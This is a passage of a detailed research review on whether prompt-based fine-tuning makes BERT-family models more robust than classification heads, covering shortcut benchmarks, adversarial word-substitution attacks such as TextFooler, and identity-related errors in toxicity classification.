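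HANS also lacks the steady trend that makes effective robustness easy to interpret. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of many such trends, reports that some changes of test data don't produce one. The results below come from *Generalization in NLI* (2021), a study of models trained on MNLI in several ways. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed.

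| Model | Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.3% | 51.0% |
| BERT-base | Adapters | 82.6% | 51.0% |
| BERT-large | Adapters | 84.8% | 57.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | Adapters | 86.3% | 57.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Adapters | 90.4% | 75.9% |

HANS accuracy barely changes as MNLI accuracy rises from 64% to 83%, but climbs quickly after that. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a particular network had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored near chance on the set, and accuracy rose rapidly among stronger models.

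Comparing models at equal MNLI accuracy hardly changes the result where the trend is flat, but it can where the trend is steep, because a small difference on MNLI can then produce a large one on HANS. Utama and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large models trained on 512 examples per class, and the prompted model led by 2.9 points on MNLI and 2.2 on HANS. If head-tuned models gain at least 0.76 HANS points per MNLI point in that range, the prompted model's higher MNLI accuracy explains its whole lead on HANS. Between Utama and colleagues' head-tuned model (81.4% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS) and the RoBERTa-large model with adapters, the average gain is about 2.6 HANS points per MNLI point. However, those two models were trained differently, and the climb may only begin above 84% on MNLI, in which case some of the lead would remain. Training a few more head-tuned models on slightly more data would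 show whether it does.

### What an average over test sets can hide

Liu and colleagues do not list HANS among the 14 datasets in their main text, so their average for inference may leave it out. For models trained on MNLI, the average would then cover only SNLI and MedNLI. Since prompting did not improve accuracy on SNLI, the improvement in the average would have to come from MedNLI.

Higher accuracy on MedNLI may have nothing to do with shortcuts. In an earlier version of the same paper, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also compared BERT-base with SciBERT, a model of the same design pretrained on scientific papers. SciBERT needed more MNLI examples to reach a given MNLI accuracy, but at equal MNLI accuracy it did better on MedNLI, probably because its pretraining data included a lot of biomedical text. Effective robustness measures any advantage on new data that in-distribution accuracy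 does not explain, including one that comes from pretraining on the relevant vocabulary.

The earlier version also counted results for individual pairs of datasets across four kinds of model change, including prompting. The model that learned from fewer examples was more robust in 28 of 75 cases, equally robust in 32, and less robust in 15. An average of such results can show a modest gain even if the method has no effect on robustness, or reduces it, on the test set that matters.

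The same thing can happen inside a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, even though accuracy on the whole set rose with in-distribution accuracy. A rising trend on SNLI or MedNLI is therefore compatible with growing reliance on a shortcut in part of the data. Because the search looked for such groups deliberately, it doesn't show how common they are among groups chosen for other reasons.

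### Zero-shot prediction

Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that zero-shot models lie on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning. One might expect them to lie above it, since they have seen no labelled examples from which to learn a dataset's quirks.

That is what happened with images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions that can classify an image from the names of the classes. Zero-shot CLIP was more robust than a classifier trained on 16 examples per class, although the two were equally accurate on the standard test set. But that classifier was a new output layer on top of CLIP's image vectors, so the comparison changed the output layer as well as the amount of training. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' zero-shot and prompt-tuned BERT both use the pretrained word-prediction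 layer. The type of output layer cannot be the whole explanation, because Awadalla and colleagues found that zero-shot question answering was more robust on average than every kind of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with prompts.

The zero-shot result also seems to conflict with Utama and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa-large does better on HANS before fine-tuning than after. This is partly because Utama and colleagues compared a zero-shot model whose accuracy on MNLI was 51% to a fine-tuned one at 84%, whereas Liu and colleagues' trend is for models of similar accuracy. Zero-shot models also don't always do well on HANS. The 530-billion-parameter generator in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* scored 51.6% without examples.

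The choice of test set probably matters more. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, zero-shot BERT scored 55.3% on HANS overall, while the model trained on 32 examples per class scored 50.8% despite being slightly better at MNLI. On SNLI, however, a model may gain accuracy by following the overlap rule it learned from MNLI. A zero-shot model that doesn't follow the rule has an advantage on HANS but lacks that gain on SNLI, so it can fall below the trend on average while relying less on word overlap.

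## Two studies of adversarially altered text

Two studies compared the methods on text altered to make a model fail. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) found that a standard few-shot prompted model loses a larger share of its accuracy on such text than a head-tuned one does. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) found that prompting makes RoBERTa considerably harder to fool. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the few-shot head in the first study had little accuracy to lose, and a good part of the prompt's lead in the second comes from averaging over four templates. Neither study measured shortcut reliance itself.

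### How the attacks work

An attack on a text classifier starts from an input it classifies correctly and searches for a small edit that changes the classifier's answer without changing the correct answer. Misspelling attacks alter characters, as in "fo01ish" for "foolish", while word-substitution attacks replace words with near-synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that both later studies use in some form.

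TextFooler needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the probability of the correct class falls:

$$I_w = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$, and the score gets an extra term if deleting $w$ changes the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the review "a dull but well-acted film" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.55 without "dull". The importance of "dull" is then 0.35.

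TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 words with similar meanings. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence model. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's prediction, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

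On IMDb film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing only about 6% of the words. The 13.6% is accuracy under attack, the share of test items that a model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. TextFooler uses the model's own probabilities to guide its search, so two models under the same attack usually face different edits.

### What an edit can reveal about shortcuts

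Jin and colleagues connect the importance ranking to Niven and Kao's finding that BERT relies on cue words. But an influential word is not necessarily a shortcut. "Dull" is a good reason to call a review negative, and a model that changes its answer when "dull" becomes "drab" may have learned too little about "drab". TextFooler can also miss real shortcuts, because it skips function words such as "the" and "none", which include some of the negation cues known to occur in inference datasets.

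A model can become both more resistant to edits and more reliant on shortcuts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports experiments in which some common forms of adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) made image classifiers rely more on irrelevant features, such as an image's background. When a model uses the background as well as the object, an attacker who can make only limited changes has to spread them over more features. The shortcut therefore makes the model harder to fool if the background still predicts the label in the test data.

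Many edits also damage the text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an attack changed "Waitress messed up 2 orders" to "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". The edit removed the complaint, so a classifier that stops calling the review negative has not made much of a mistake.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers whether single substitutions preserved the meaning of the surrounding text. TextFooler did best of four attacks, but on average the workers agreed that only 24% of its substitutions preserved the meaning. A successful attack usually changes several words, and every change has to preserve the meaning. If the substitutions are independent, the chance that three all do so is about $0.24^3$,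 or 1.4%. Using the same assumption and allowing for the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning.

That is a strict standard, because an edit can spoil a sentence without changing the right label. Raman and colleagues tested the labels more directly by giving graduate students 83 original BoolQ passages and 167 altered by TextFooler, each with a yes/no question. The students answered 85% of the questions correctly with the original passages and 74% with the altered ones. So most altered passages still supported the right answer, even though all of them had led a prompted model to answer incorrectly.

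### ALBERT with 64 examples per class

Nookala and colleagues avoided most of the damaged text by using AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered test items. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) described the set in *Adversarial GLUE* and created it from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. They ran word-level attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the full GLUE data, and kept only edits that changed at most 15% of the words and made all of these models give wrong answers. Five people then labelled each item, and it stayed in the set only if at least four chose the original label. The automatic and human checks together removed about 90% of the machine-made edits.

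Some AdvGLUE items come closer to testing shortcut reliance. In one type, Wang and colleagues add irrelevant statements such as "and false is not true" to a hypothesis, partly to see whether negation words mislead the model. Items with this or similar added text make up about a fifth of the MNLI part. However, Nookala and colleagues report one score per task, so their results do not separate these items from those with misspellings or synonym substitutions.

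They trained ALBERT-xxlarge on 64 examples per class and compared five set-ups:

- a few-shot classification head;
- LM-BFF with a handwritten prompt and solved examples in the input;
- PET, here reduced to four prompted models with different templates or label words, whose predictions they averaged;
- iPET, which also learns from 500 unlabelled texts and uses two labelled samples of 64 per class;
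- a head trained on all the labelled data.

Their main measure is the relative drop, the decrease in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE, divided by GLUE accuracy. The last column of the table is an additional calculation explained below.

| Method | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Relative drop | Drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, K = 64 | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% | 70% |
| LM-BFF, K = 64 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 81% |
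| PET, K = 64 | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% | 63% |
| iPET, K = 64 | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% | 62% |
| Head, all data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% | 69% |

The few-shot head has the smallest relative drop of the five models, and Nookala and colleagues conclude that LM-BFF is much less robust. But the two models have almost the same accuracy on the altered text, at 50.9% and 51.3%. The head's drop is smaller mostly because its accuracy on ordinary text is 15 points lower. Choosing LM-BFF over the head would therefore give up no accuracy on altered text and gain a lot on ordinary text.

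A relative drop favors models that have learned little, because random guessing does equally well on both sets and so shows no drop. Four of the six scores in the average come from tasks with two labels and two come from MNLI, which has three, so random guessing would average about 44%. The last column shows the relative drop after subtracting this from both accuracies. By this measure, the few-shot head loses about as much as the fully trained one, PET and iPET lose the least, and LM-BFF still loses the most.

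Prompt-based models can also be compared with head-tuned models of the same ordinary accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did for data from other sources. A straight line through the scores of the two head-tuned models in the table predicts about 56% on AdvGLUE for a head-tuned model that scores 81.4% on GLUE. LM-BFF is nearly 5 points below that line, while PET and iPET are each a little over 2 points above it. A line through two models is a crude baseline, though. The fully trained head-tuned model's scores on altered text also match those that Wang and colleagues had already published for ALBERT-xxlarge, so Nookala and colleagues may have reused them. If they did, the two head-tuned models had different training settings.

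The averages also hide large differences between tasks. QNLI, in this table, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| AdvGLUE accuracy, K = 64 | Head | LM-BFF | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.2% | 54.1% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| QQP | 57.2% | 46.2% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| MNLI, matched | 37.7% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 41.6% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 47.2% |
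| RTE | 53.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| QNLI | 59.6% | 61.5% | 67.9% | 57.4% |

LM-BFF beats the head on three tasks and loses on three. The two largest gaps, on QQP and matched MNLI, are among the least certain because the head's scores on those tasks have standard deviations of about 9 points over five runs. Nookala and colleagues list the same LM-BFF configuration twice for matched MNLI, with adversarial accuracies of 47.1% and 51.6%. A difference of 0.4 points between averages is well within this noise.

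PET does better than LM-BFF on every task except RTE. Nookala and colleagues credit PET's use of several prompts, which seems plausible, but LM-BFF also trained for 1,000 steps, compared with 250 for each PET model, and only LM-BFF puts solved examples in the input. The study didn't include a plain prompted model with a single template, so its results can't show which difference matters.

More labelled data did not clearly make LM-BFF less vulnerable. Nookala and colleagues write that the relative drop shrinks slightly on both tasks they tested, but their figures show this only for SST-2.

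| LM-BFF | SST-2 | Altered SST-2 | Drop | MNLI | Altered MNLI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 16 | 92.6% | 56.5% | 39% | 69.1% | 49.1% | 29% |
| K = 64 | 94.0% | 54.1% | 42% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 39% |
| K = 256 | 94.7% | 63.1% | 33% | 83.2% | 53.6% | 36% |

On MNLI, accuracy drops least for the model trained on the fewest examples, 16 per class, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. The same effect made the few-shot head look better than it was.

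The fixed test set has its own bias because Wang and colleagues selected the word-level edits that fooled fully trained BERT and RoBERTa models. Phang and colleagues found that examples selected this way most reduce the performance of models that resemble those used to select them. The fully trained head may therefore look weaker than it would on edits chosen differently, so it is risky to conclude that PET and iPET are more robust than full training.

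### RoBERTa-base with all the training data

Raman and colleagues compared models that were equally accurate on unaltered text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full training sets, either with a classification head or with prompts, and attacked each model separately on 1,000 test items. The prompted model receives each input in four templates and averages the scores of the answer words. The results below are means of three runs. AG News is a dataset of news articles on four topics.

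| Test | BoolQ, head | BoolQ, prompt | AG News, head | AG News, prompt | SST-2, head | SST-2, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.6% | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| TextFooler | 28.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 51.5% | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| TextBugger | 38.3% | 46.8% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 65.4% | 69.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 48.1% | 61.5% | 79.1% | 85.3% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Misspellings | 42.9% | 51.6% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 50.5% |

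TextBugger is similar to TextFooler but considers fewer replacements for each word, and BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacements. The prompted model does better in all twelve comparisons under attack, by 8 points on average. It leads by at most 1.4 points on unaltered text, so a low starting point cannot explain this result, although it did explain the result for the few-shot head.

Raman and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on small fractions of the data. When the two kinds were equally accurate on unaltered text, the prompted models were again harder to fool. On AG News, a prompted model trained on 5% of the examples resisted TextFooler about as well as a head-tuned model trained on all of them.

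On BoolQ, the prompted model scored 42.9% under TextFooler, compared with 39.0% for a head-tuned model with adversarial training. Adding adversarial training to the prompted model raised its score to 52.2%.

These results provide little evidence about known shortcuts, since the attacks do not target any. The closest case is MRPC, a paraphrase dataset on which Raman and colleagues ran the same attacks. Editing one sentence in a pair reduces the word overlap between them, which could mislead a model that relies on overlap. Under TextFooler, the prompted model's accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 41.5% for the model with a classification head. But Raman and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two labels, so the lead could come from either.

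### Removing the random weights

The dense layer in RoBERTa-base's usual classification head has 768 × 768 random starting weights, about 590,000 in all, while the output layer has only 768 for each class. Raman and colleagues suspected that training through random layers distorts the pretrained ones, and they built four variants of the model to test this:

- ProjectCLS has only the small random output layer, without the dense layer.
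- CLSPrompt has no new layers. It scores the answer words with the pretrained word-prediction layer, but at the [CLS] position instead of at a [MASK].
- LPFT ("linear probe, then fine-tune") has the same single layer as ProjectCLS, but with a better starting point. With the pretrained network frozen, a logistic regression first learns to predict the class from the [CLS] vectors. Its weights become the starting weights of the output layer, and fine-tuning then updates the whole model.
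- DenseLPFT follows the LPFT procedure but puts the random dense layer back.

The last column of the next table is the average lead over the ordinary head across the two datasets and two attacks.

| Model | Random layers | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | Dense and output | 28.2% | 38.3% | 42.9% | 61.8% | – |
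| DenseLPFT | Dense | 33.9% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 64.5% | 3.5 |
| ProjectCLS | Output | 37.4% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 65.2% | 5.9 |
| LPFT | None | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 6.6 |
| CLSPrompt | None | 36.5% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 6.3 |
| Prompt, one template | None | 35.9% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 6.3 |
| Prompt, four templates | None | 42.9% | 49.8% | 51.4% | 68.7% | 10.4 |

These figures differ from some in Raman and colleagues' text, which gives ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt an average lead of about 8 points and DenseLPFT a lead of over 10. Two of their tables also give different figures for the four-template model on BoolQ under TextBugger, 46.8% and 49.8%. Using the lower figure would reduce the last average lead from 10.4 to 9.7 points.

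The randomly initialized dense layer causes most of the loss in performance. Removing it raises scores by nearly 6 points on average, and adding it to LPFT lowers them by about 3. Randomly initializing the small output layer has little effect, since ProjectCLS does this and performs almost as well as LPFT, which does not. CLSPrompt's word-prediction layer contains a dense layer of the same size, but with pretrained weights, and CLSPrompt performs about as well as ProjectCLS, so having an extra layer does not by itself explain the loss.

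More surprisingly, the single-template prompt does not consistently outperform these variants. On BoolQ under TextFooler it scores 35.9%, below LPFT's 37.5%. On AG News it beats LPFT by 2.1 points under TextFooler and 0.1 under TextBugger. Leaving out one layer can apparently give a head-tuned RoBERTa model most of the benefit of a single prompt.

Batch size may also favour the prompted models. Raman and colleagues used batches of 8 for prompted models and 32 for the ordinary head, at the same learning rate, so a prompted model makes four times as many weight updates in each pass through the data. They do not report the batch size for the four variants.

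### Pretraining and answer words

Raman and colleagues also propose that prompting helps because the model already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. To test this, they trained models with a classification head and models with a prompt from scratch, without any pretraining. On BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 14.8% with the head and 11.7% with a single-template prompt. On AG News, it was 13.4% and 12.2%. Standard deviations were as high as 4.3 points, so these differences are weak evidence that either method is more robust.

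The prompt's advantage therefore depends on pretraining, but the experiment cannot show why, because the explanation based on random weights and the one based on the pretraining task predict the same result. Without pretraining, the word-prediction layer is random too, and there are no pretrained features for a random head to distort.

Replacing the answer words had little effect, so the models' robustness does not come from the meaning of those words. With first names such as "Jack" and "John" as answers, the four-template model scored 42.1% under TextFooler on BoolQ, compared with 42.9% for "true" and "false". On AG News, it scored 50.3% instead of 51.5%. Le Scao and Rush had found something similar for accuracy on MNLI. Raman and colleagues also tested vocabulary entries that RoBERTa had never been trained on, and the model still scored 41.2% on BoolQ.

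The prompted models that use names or unused vocabulary entries as answers beat ProjectCLS, which scored 37.4%, and Raman and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretraining task. But those models, unlike ProjectCLS, average over four templates. A fair comparison would use a single template, and with one the difference disappears on BoolQ.

### Averaging over templates

An attacker has to find an edit that changes the combined answer of all four templates, but an edit that works with one wording may have less effect with another. Raman and colleagues tested this by training models with one to four templates.

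| Templates | BoolQ, unaltered | BoolQ, TextFooler | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 35.9% | 94.6% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 37.4% | 94.5% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 40.8% | 94.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 42.9% | 94.3% | 51.4% |

The improvement was steady on BoolQ but less regular on AG News, where three templates did no better than one. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same on both datasets.

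The single template in the BoolQ row, "I think [MASK]", is the weakest of the four. Used alone, the others scored between 36.1% and 38.5%, and the average over all four was 37.2%. Even a nonsensical template, "Ruby emerald [MASK]", scored 36.8%. The four templates together beat the best single one by 4.4 points, so averaging across the templates does more than protect against an unlucky choice.

The next table uses this to divide up the prompt's lead over the ordinary head for TextFooler. The BoolQ figures are based on the average of the four single templates. For AG News, only one single-template result is available.

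| Step | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Leave out the random dense layer | +9.2 | +3.8 |
| Replace the remaining head with one template | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Average over four templates | +5.7 | +2.9 |
| Prompt, four templates | 42.9% | 51.5% |

Averaging accounts for about 40% of the lead on BoolQ and a third on AG News. Using the published 35.9% for BoolQ instead of the average raises the BoolQ share to nearly half. Leaving out the dense layer explains most of the rest. The prompt itself accounts for none of the lead on BoolQ and about 2 points on AG News, where the standard deviations of the scores involved are between 1 and 2 points.

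Averaging can also be done without a prompt. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each input, replaced random words in each with similar ones, and added up the scores. For a head-tuned BERT model on AG News, this cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 10.3% without retraining, though accuracy on unaltered text fell from 94.6% to 87.9%. This method is only loosely comparable to averaging over templates, because replacing random words can undo the attacker's replacements, which a new template cannot do. Still, the result shows that a head-tuned model can benefit greatly from averaging. Raman and colleagues did not test any form of averaging with a head.

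### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Nookala and colleagues describe their head as a softmax classifier on top of the [CLS] representation. ALBERT, like BERT, has a pretrained layer at that position, so their head probably had no large random layer. If so, the right comparison in Raman and colleagues' study is with ProjectCLS, over which a single template gains between −0.2 and 1.9 points. The 0.4-point difference between LM-BFF and the few-shot head on AdvGLUE is consistent with that range.

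Using several templates also helped in both studies. PET, which averages over four, scored 5.9 points higher on AdvGLUE than LM-BFF. In Raman and colleagues' study, averaging added 5.7 points on BoolQ and 2.9 on AG News. The similar size of these gains is partly coincidence, because PET averages four separately trained models, whereas Raman and colleagues average four readings by the same model. LM-BFF also does some averaging, over different sets of solved examples, but without a clear benefit.

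Two results are harder to explain. First, LM-BFF was much more accurate than the few-shot head on ordinary text but no more accurate on altered text. The dense layer cannot explain this. The solved examples in LM-BFF's input are an obvious possible cause, but nobody has tested their effect separately.

The second concerns BERT-base, which Raman and colleagues also attacked. Its head has only the small random output layer, so prompting should help it less than it helps RoBERTa-base. But under TextFooler, prompting BERT-base with four templates beat using the head by 9.3 points on BoolQ and 8.8 on AG News, while prompting RoBERTa-base beat ProjectCLS by only 5.5 and 4.8. Averaging over templates may help BERT more, but there are no single-template results for BERT to check this.

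Yang and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of OPT, a family of text generators, on IMDb, with and without a classification head, and attacked the models with word substitutions. In the two smallest models, with 125 and 350 million parameters, the attack succeeded about 8 points more often against the version with a head. From 1.3 billion parameters up, the difference was never more than 1.4 points. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base are close in size to the smallest OPT model. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack, which follows the model's gradients and finds its direction more easily through a classification head. If they are right, some of the head's apparent weakness depends on the choice of attack.

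### Transfer between sentiment datasets

Raman and colleagues ran one experiment on unaltered text from other sources, which is easier to compare with Liu and colleagues' work. They trained RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets and tested every model on all five. They report an average of 89.65% for prompting, 2 points more than for the ordinary head and 1.3 more than for LPFT. These averages include the five cases where the training and test data come from the same dataset, which the table shows separately.

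| Model | Same dataset (5 tests) | Other datasets (20 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| LPFT | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Prompt | 91.6% | 89.2% |

On other datasets, the prompted models score 2.5 points higher than the head and almost 2 points higher than LPFT, though all three have nearly the same accuracy on their own data. Liu and colleagues found that prompting's advantage on sentiment was essentially gone by about 130 examples, but they used BERT-base, whose head lacks the random dense layer. LPFT also avoids that layer and closes less than a third of the gap here, so most of the lead must have another source. Averaging over templates could explain it, but Raman and colleagues report no transfer results for single templates.

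Four of the five datasets consist of film reviews, and some are hardly different sources. The prompted model trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews scored 92.4% on SST-2, while the model trained on SST-2 scored 91.3%. A shortcut that works for one set of film reviews would probably work for the others. The fifth dataset consists of Amazon product reviews, on which models trained on film reviews averaged 92.5% with prompts and 89.2% with a head. The prompted models' lead of 3.3 points is larger than their overall lead but, like higher accuracy on MedNLI, it may have nothing to do with shortcuts.

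## Toxicity classification and accuracy across identity groups

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, compared the two kinds of output layer on detecting toxic online comments, a task where the mention of an identity group, such as Muslims or gay people, is a known shortcut. They trained BERT models with a classification head and similar models that fill in a masked label, each in four sizes. At three of the four sizes, the masked-label model had higher worst-group accuracy, by 2 to 5 points. The published figures suggest that this gain came from labelling more comments as toxic, and they give no sign that the masked-label model relied less on identity mentions.

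### Identity mentions in CivilComments

The comments come from CivilComments, a collection of reader comments on online articles. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing classifiers under changed conditions, includes a version with about 450,000 comments. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment, which was labeled toxic if most of them considered it toxic. Crowd workers also marked which of eight identities a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it.

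*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity in the training data are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A model can therefore improve its training score by treating the mention as a sign of toxicity. It will then tend to flag harmless comments such as "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?"

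The next table shows this. *WILDS* reports the accuracies for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained with a classification head and a method that balances the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. The toxic shares are calculated from the group sizes in the test set.

| Identity mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy, non-toxic | Accuracy, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
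| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

When a larger share of the comments about a group are toxic, the model misclassifies more of the harmless ones. Accuracy on comments that mention Black people is 20 points lower than on those that mention Christians when the comment is harmless, and 10 points higher when it is toxic. This is probably not because comments about some groups are harder to judge, since that should lower accuracy on both labels.

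The usual summary of such results is worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. It is a poor measure of this shortcut because only 11% of the comments are toxic, so ordinary training biases a model towards predicting "not toxic". Without balancing the labels, DistilBERT had 92.2% accuracy overall and 56.0% on its worst group, and it did worse on toxic comments in general. Showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, although this method uses no information about identities. If the worst group is toxic comments about Black people, for example, treating a mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity would raise accuracy on that group.

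### Training with a masked label

Kasa and colleagues add a separator and a label token to the end of each comment. During training they always hide the label, along with some of the comment's words, as in BERT's pretraining, and the model predicts all the hidden tokens. At the usual rate of 15%, a comment of 60 tokens has about nine hidden tokens besides the label, so most of the training signal comes from predicting the comment's words. At test time they hide only the label, and the model picks the label token with the higher score. The comparison model has a linear head on the [CLS] vector and learns only from the labels.

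Like prompt-based fine-tuning, this uses the word-prediction layer to give the answer. But no question or phrase surrounds the blank, and the answer appears to be a special token instead of a word like "toxic". If those tokens are new to the vocabulary, their output weights start random, as a new classification head's do. The training loss also differs from those of LM-BFF, which trains only on the answer word, and PET, which gives other words very little weight.

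Models at three of the four sizes were also not pretrained. Both output layers start from random weights in those models, so only the comparison between the two pretrained models can test whether a pretrained word-prediction layer contains useful knowledge.

### Results at four model sizes

| Model | Head, all comments | Head, worst group | Masked label, all comments | Masked label, worst group |
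|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3.3 million parameters) | 91.6% | 38.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Medium (30.3 million) | 91.7% | 43.3% | 92.3% | 48.3% |
| Large (120.4 million) | 91.9% | 42.2% | 92.1% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained (about 110 million) | 93.0% | 44.8% | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The small masked-label model's accuracy of 88.6% is what a model would get by always answering "not toxic". Idrissi and colleagues count 88.7% of the training comments as non-toxic, and the test set has similar proportions. The weighted F1 score, which averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to their size, confirms this. If a share $p$ of the comments is non-toxic and the model always says so, its precision on that class is $p$, its recall is 1, and its F1 score on toxic comments is zero. The weighted average is then

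$$F_1 = p \cdot \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.8863$ this gives 0.833, which matches the published figure. The small model therefore labels all or nearly all comments "not toxic", which explains its worst-group accuracy of zero. It has not learned to distinguish comments at all, so it does not rely on identity mentions. The small GPT-2 model in the same study has the same three scores. A model that never answers "toxic" fails on every toxic comment, whoever the comment mentions, although Kasa and colleagues describe GPT-2's zero as a complete failure on the hardest identity group.

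The failure is probably due to limited capacity. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, an earlier study with a similar design, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models on nine datasets. Only the models with a head kept improving as the training data grew. A very small network may not be able to learn both the comments' wording and their labels.

### Detecting more toxic comments

For the larger models, the same two published scores show how many toxic comments each one finds. Let $t$ be the share of comments that are toxic, about 0.114, $e$ the model's error rate, and $a$ the share of all comments that are toxic and correctly labelled. Then

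$$F_1 = t\,\frac{2a}{2a+e} + (1-t)\,\frac{2(1-e-a)}{2(1-e-a)+e}$$

where the first term is for toxic comments and the second for the rest. The pretrained model with a head has an error rate of 0.070 and a weighted F1 score of 0.925. This gives $a \approx 0.063$, so the model detects about 0.063 / 0.114, or 55%, of the toxic comments. Rounding in the published scores makes these estimates uncertain by two or three points.

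| Model | Toxic comments detected | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, head | 54% | 43.3% | 11 |
| Medium, masked label | 61% | 48.3% | 13 |
| Large, head | 50% | 42.2% | 8 |
| Large, masked label | 60% | 44.2% | 16 |
| Pretrained, head | 55% | 44.8% | 10 |
| Pretrained, masked label | 61% | 50.0% | 11 |

Kasa and colleagues do not report which group has the lowest accuracy, but it almost certainly consists of toxic comments, because the pretrained model with a head misses nearly half of toxic comments and wrongly flags only about 2% of non-toxic ones.

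The masked-label models detect 6 to 10 points more toxic comments overall than the models with a classification head, but their lead on the worst group is only 2 to 5 points. For toxic comments, their worst group is therefore no closer to the average than it is with a classification head, and at the large size it is further away. One would expect this if the masked label made the models more likely to answer "toxic" in general.

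In the pretrained models, this readiness to flag comments raises the share of harmless comments flagged from about 2% to about 3.5% and lowers overall accuracy by half a point. Lowering the decision threshold of the model with a head might have had much the same effect. The medium masked-label model, by contrast, finds more toxic comments with hardly any more false alarms. It seems to be a better classifier, perhaps because predicting the comments' words partly makes up for its lack of pretraining.

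Comparing false-alarm rates across identity groups would be a more direct test. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports that, in the original CivilComments data, false alarms tended to be most frequent for comments mentioning gay people, Muslims, Jews or Black people. If the masked-label model relied less on identity mentions, its false-alarm rates for these comments should be closer to its rates for comments mentioning, for example, Christians. The 2026 study gives no results for individual groups.

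### One seed and two changes at once

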